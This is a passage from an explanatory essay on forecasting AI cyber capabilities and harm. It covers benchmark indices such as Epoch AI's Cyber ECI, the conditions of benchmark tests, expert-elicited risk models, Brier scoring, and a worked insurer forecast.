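- **The general trend can change.** A forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year, because reasoning models were about to appear.
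- **One number can't describe every skill.** Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one about locating photographs. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an extension with four skills instead of one.

The same data allow a rough check on whether attention inflates scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared recent benchmarks on which leading AI companies had reported results with those on which they had not. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to two to three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reporting a score is only a crude sign of effort, and the comparison could not include tasks without a benchmark. Still, the result does not support the idea that the benchmarks companies favour greatly exaggerate general progress.

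Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* includes a Cyber ECI. The general index contains almost no security benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34. Epoch AI adjusts the scale so that cyber scores rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The Cyber ECI therefore can't show whether cyber skills have improved faster than others over the long run, which is what a forecaster correcting for selection would most like to know.

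An index of many benchmarks, such as the Cyber ECI, can show sudden jumps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the version of Claude Mythos Preview released to partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks in the Cyber ECI measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. No unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find flaws in source code, so even an index of many benchmarks can have a large gap in coverage.

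### Write down the test conditions

A forecast of "the best score" is incomplete unless it says how many attempts a model gets, how much computing it may use, which tools it has, and whether its safeguards are on. These conditions vary even within the Cyber ECI. The last column below shows what a model would score if it had a 10% chance on every attempt at every task, with independent attempts:

| Benchmark | Rule for success | Score |
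|---|---|---|
| Cybench | One attempt | 10% |
| Anthropic's smart-contract benchmark | At least one success in 8 | 57% |
| OpenAI's CTF tasks | At least one success in 12 | 72% |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges | At least one success in 16 | 81% |

Some benchmarks allow more attempts than others, and the statistical model can partly correct for this by treating those benchmarks as easier. It can't do so if the rule on attempts changes between one AI model and the next. A forecaster should therefore fix the rule in advance, or use the same data to make separate forecasts for different attackers, such as a criminal who spends $10 on each target and a government that can run a thousand attempts.

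A forecast should also account for the highest achievable score. ExploitGym is a benchmark built from 898 real vulnerabilities. Its builders estimated that only 60 to 70% of them can be fully exploited, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum score. With that maximum, a model that scored 50% would have solved about 77% of what was possible, and a forecast of 80% could not come true.

Counts of real vulnerabilities depend on the budget too. After Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, 21 notable organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities in their software in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so the rise may partly reflect more searching rather than a better model. In curl, a heavily checked program whose maintainers had already used other AI tools, Mythos Preview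 found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI therefore considers the improvement in finding flaws much less certain than the improvement in exploiting them. A fairer comparison would give an older model the same budget and software.

### From a score to an estimate of harm

A benchmark score is not enough to predict how many attacks will succeed or how much damage they will do, because that also depends on how many people try, which targets they choose and how defenders respond. The French non-profit SaferAI has worked on connecting these quantities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) proposes giving experts benchmark results and asking them for probabilities.

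*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this idea to specific attack scenarios. It first estimates the risk without AI, then asks how the estimates change for a model with given scores on Cybench and BountyBench, another security benchmark. A Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities and the links between them, combines the answers. In a very simple version:

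expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

A computer draws a value for each quantity from the range that experts consider plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. This produces a range of possible harm instead of a single figure, and shows which quantity causes most of the uncertainty. Because the quantities are multiplied, moderate increases can combine into a large one. If AI raised the number of attempts by 50% and the chance of success by 20%, expected harm would rise by 80% (1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8).

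*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general approach, which borrows tools from established safety engineering, including the Delphi method. In this method, experts make their estimates privately, see the others' anonymous estimates and reasons, and then revise their own. This reduces the influence of whoever is most senior or speaks first, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody in the group has.

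A forecaster should report each expert's estimate, not only the average, and find out why the estimates differ. Suppose three experts think a new model would multiply successful attacks by 1.1, 1.5 and 4. The average is 2.2, which would justify buying a defence that is worthwhile only if attacks at least double. But two of the three experts expect much less than a doubling, so the decision depends entirely on the third. The estimates may differ because one expert expects defenders to use the same model, while another expects attackers to move first.

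Real disagreements between forecasters can be just as large. Before the 2025 laboratory trial, virologists' forecast of how many unaided novices would succeed was almost four times that of superforecasters. Averaging the two forecasts would have given a figure that was much too high, because the virologists, who had the most relevant training, were further from the truth. Experts may know what makes a task hard for them without knowing how beginners will cope.

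The SaferAI work also uses language models to produce some of the estimates and compares them with human ones. This makes a risk model easier to update when new scores come out. But agreement between several runs of one language model is weaker evidence than agreement between several experts, because the runs share the same training and probably the same mistakes.

### Keep score

A forecaster can find out whether any of this helps only by comparing forecasts with results. For yes-or-no questions, a common measure is the Brier score:

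Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.64. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides one of the larger forecasting records. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. On those questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall.

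That overall result may hide a difference on AI. According to the Longterm Wiki, a partly machine-written reference site, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress outcomes that occurred, compared with 24.6% from the experts. If these figures are right, both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so. However, a fair score would also include the outcomes that did not occur. Scoring only those that did favours anyone who expects fast progress. A person who gave 90% to every possible breakthrough would score well on the ones that happened, and their errors on the others would not count.

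Forecasting records also have a selection problem, because questions that resolve quickly enter the record first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that other tournament questions run until 2030, and that only their results will show how short-term accuracy relates to accuracy over five to eight years. Some forecasts may never resolve. The forecasters who predicted the laboratory trial also predicted the result of a 2026 repeat, but nobody can score those predictions unless someone runs it.

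AI forecasting in general has the same shortage. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field lacks resolved forecasts and independent checks of its influential models. Language models wrote most of the first draft of this RAND study, and researchers directed and checked the work. The study recommends conditional forecasts, which state what will happen under different decisions. For a neglected security task, one forecast could assume that research spending stays the same and another that it increases tenfold. At most one of these conditions can come true, so at least one forecast will remain unscored, but comparing the two shows how much progress the forecaster expects the extra spending to cause.

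### Why not just extend the trend line?

Critics could object that all this is unnecessary because simple trend lines have often matched or beaten elaborate models. Epoch AI calls extending a line on a graph the "bread and butter" of AI forecasting and says it works well enough to be a state-of-the-art approach. Even Ho, Denain and colleagues suggest that extending a benchmark's own scores may sometimes be better than using their general model. Every added step adds assumptions that can be wrong, and a forecaster who can adjust many of them can produce almost any answer.

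The objection is a good reason to keep each step simple, but trend lines have been wrong too. A line through the CIFAR-10 robustness record would have missed the June 2022 result by more than the forecasters did, and later models exceeded both of AISI's trends for cyber time horizons.

A trend line describes only the tasks it is based on. Extending the average of the 31 benchmarks in the earlier example could predict those benchmarks perfectly and still be about seven points a year too high for all 100 tasks. Weighting removes this bias but adds noise. If the measured gain on each benchmark had a random error of 6 points, weighting would raise the standard error of the average from about 1.1 to 1.6 points, a small increase compared with the seven-point bias. If benchmarks covered hard and tractable tasks almost equally, the bias would be tiny and the plain average could be the better choice.

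Forecasters should record a simple trend-line forecast next to the corrected one, score both, and drop any correction that does not improve the scores over many questions.

### A worked cyber forecast

A hypothetical insurer covers 1,000 medium-sized companies. At the end of 2026, it wants to forecast how capable AI will be by December 2027 at the tasks involved in attacking those companies, and how that would affect claims. All the numbers below are invented for illustration, except the rate of general progress.

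The insurer's staff read reports of past attacks and list 40 tasks, without checking which ones have benchmarks. They divide them by how quickly someone can check the result:

| | Tasks | With a benchmark | Average score now | Forecast for December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to check | 16 | 12 | 60% | 88% |
| Slow to check | 24 | 3 | 20% | 36% |

The plain average of the 15 benchmarks is 52%. To correct for coverage, the staff give each benchmark in the first group a weight of 16 ÷ 12 = 1.33 and each in the second a weight of 24 ÷ 3 = 8. The weighted average is 36%.

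The forecast column is based on an assumed gain of 0.55 capability units for the leading models in 2027, the rate that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated from earlier data. The assumed slope is 2.9 for the quick tasks, similar to the rough figure for Cybench, and 1.5 for the slow ones. The quick tasks start at 60%, which is 0.41 in log-odds. Adding 2.9 × 0.55 = 1.6 gives 2.0, which corresponds to 88%. The same calculation takes the slow tasks from 20% to 36%. The plain average would therefore rise to 78%, but the weighted average only to 57%.

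The three slow tasks with benchmarks may not be typical of the other 21. The staff think the average score on those 21 could end up anywhere from 5% to 60%, which gives a range of 41% to 69% for the whole list. This range covers only the uncertainty about unmeasured tasks. A change in the pace of general progress would widen it.

The forecast assumes one attempt per task, up to 50 million tokens per attempt, standard security tools and no safeguards. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the score would be lower, by about 12 points if each doubling of the limit added 5 points.

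The insurer then gives five experts the score forecast and these conditions, and asks how many successful attacks to expect on its customers in 2028. There were 20 in 2026. After discussing their reasons, the experts answer 20, 24, 30, 40 and 100, which gives a median of 30 and an average of about 43. The expert who said 20 expects companies to use the same AI models to find and repair their flaws, while the one who said 100 expects criminals to attack many more companies once each attempt costs almost nothing. The insurer reports the whole range, because reserves based on the median would be far too small if the highest estimate were right.

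Finally, the staff write down a 25% chance that the average success rate over all 40 tasks will exceed 65% in December 2027, so that their forecast can be scored. A colleague who extrapolates the plain benchmark average gives it 90%. If the result is 58%, the staff's Brier score is 0.06 and the colleague's is 0.81 (lower is better). If the result is 70%, the staff score 0.56 and the colleague 0.01, and the insurer should ask whether the slow tasks were as hard as its staff assumed. To score either forecast, someone will have to test the models on at least a random sample of the 25 tasks that have no benchmark.
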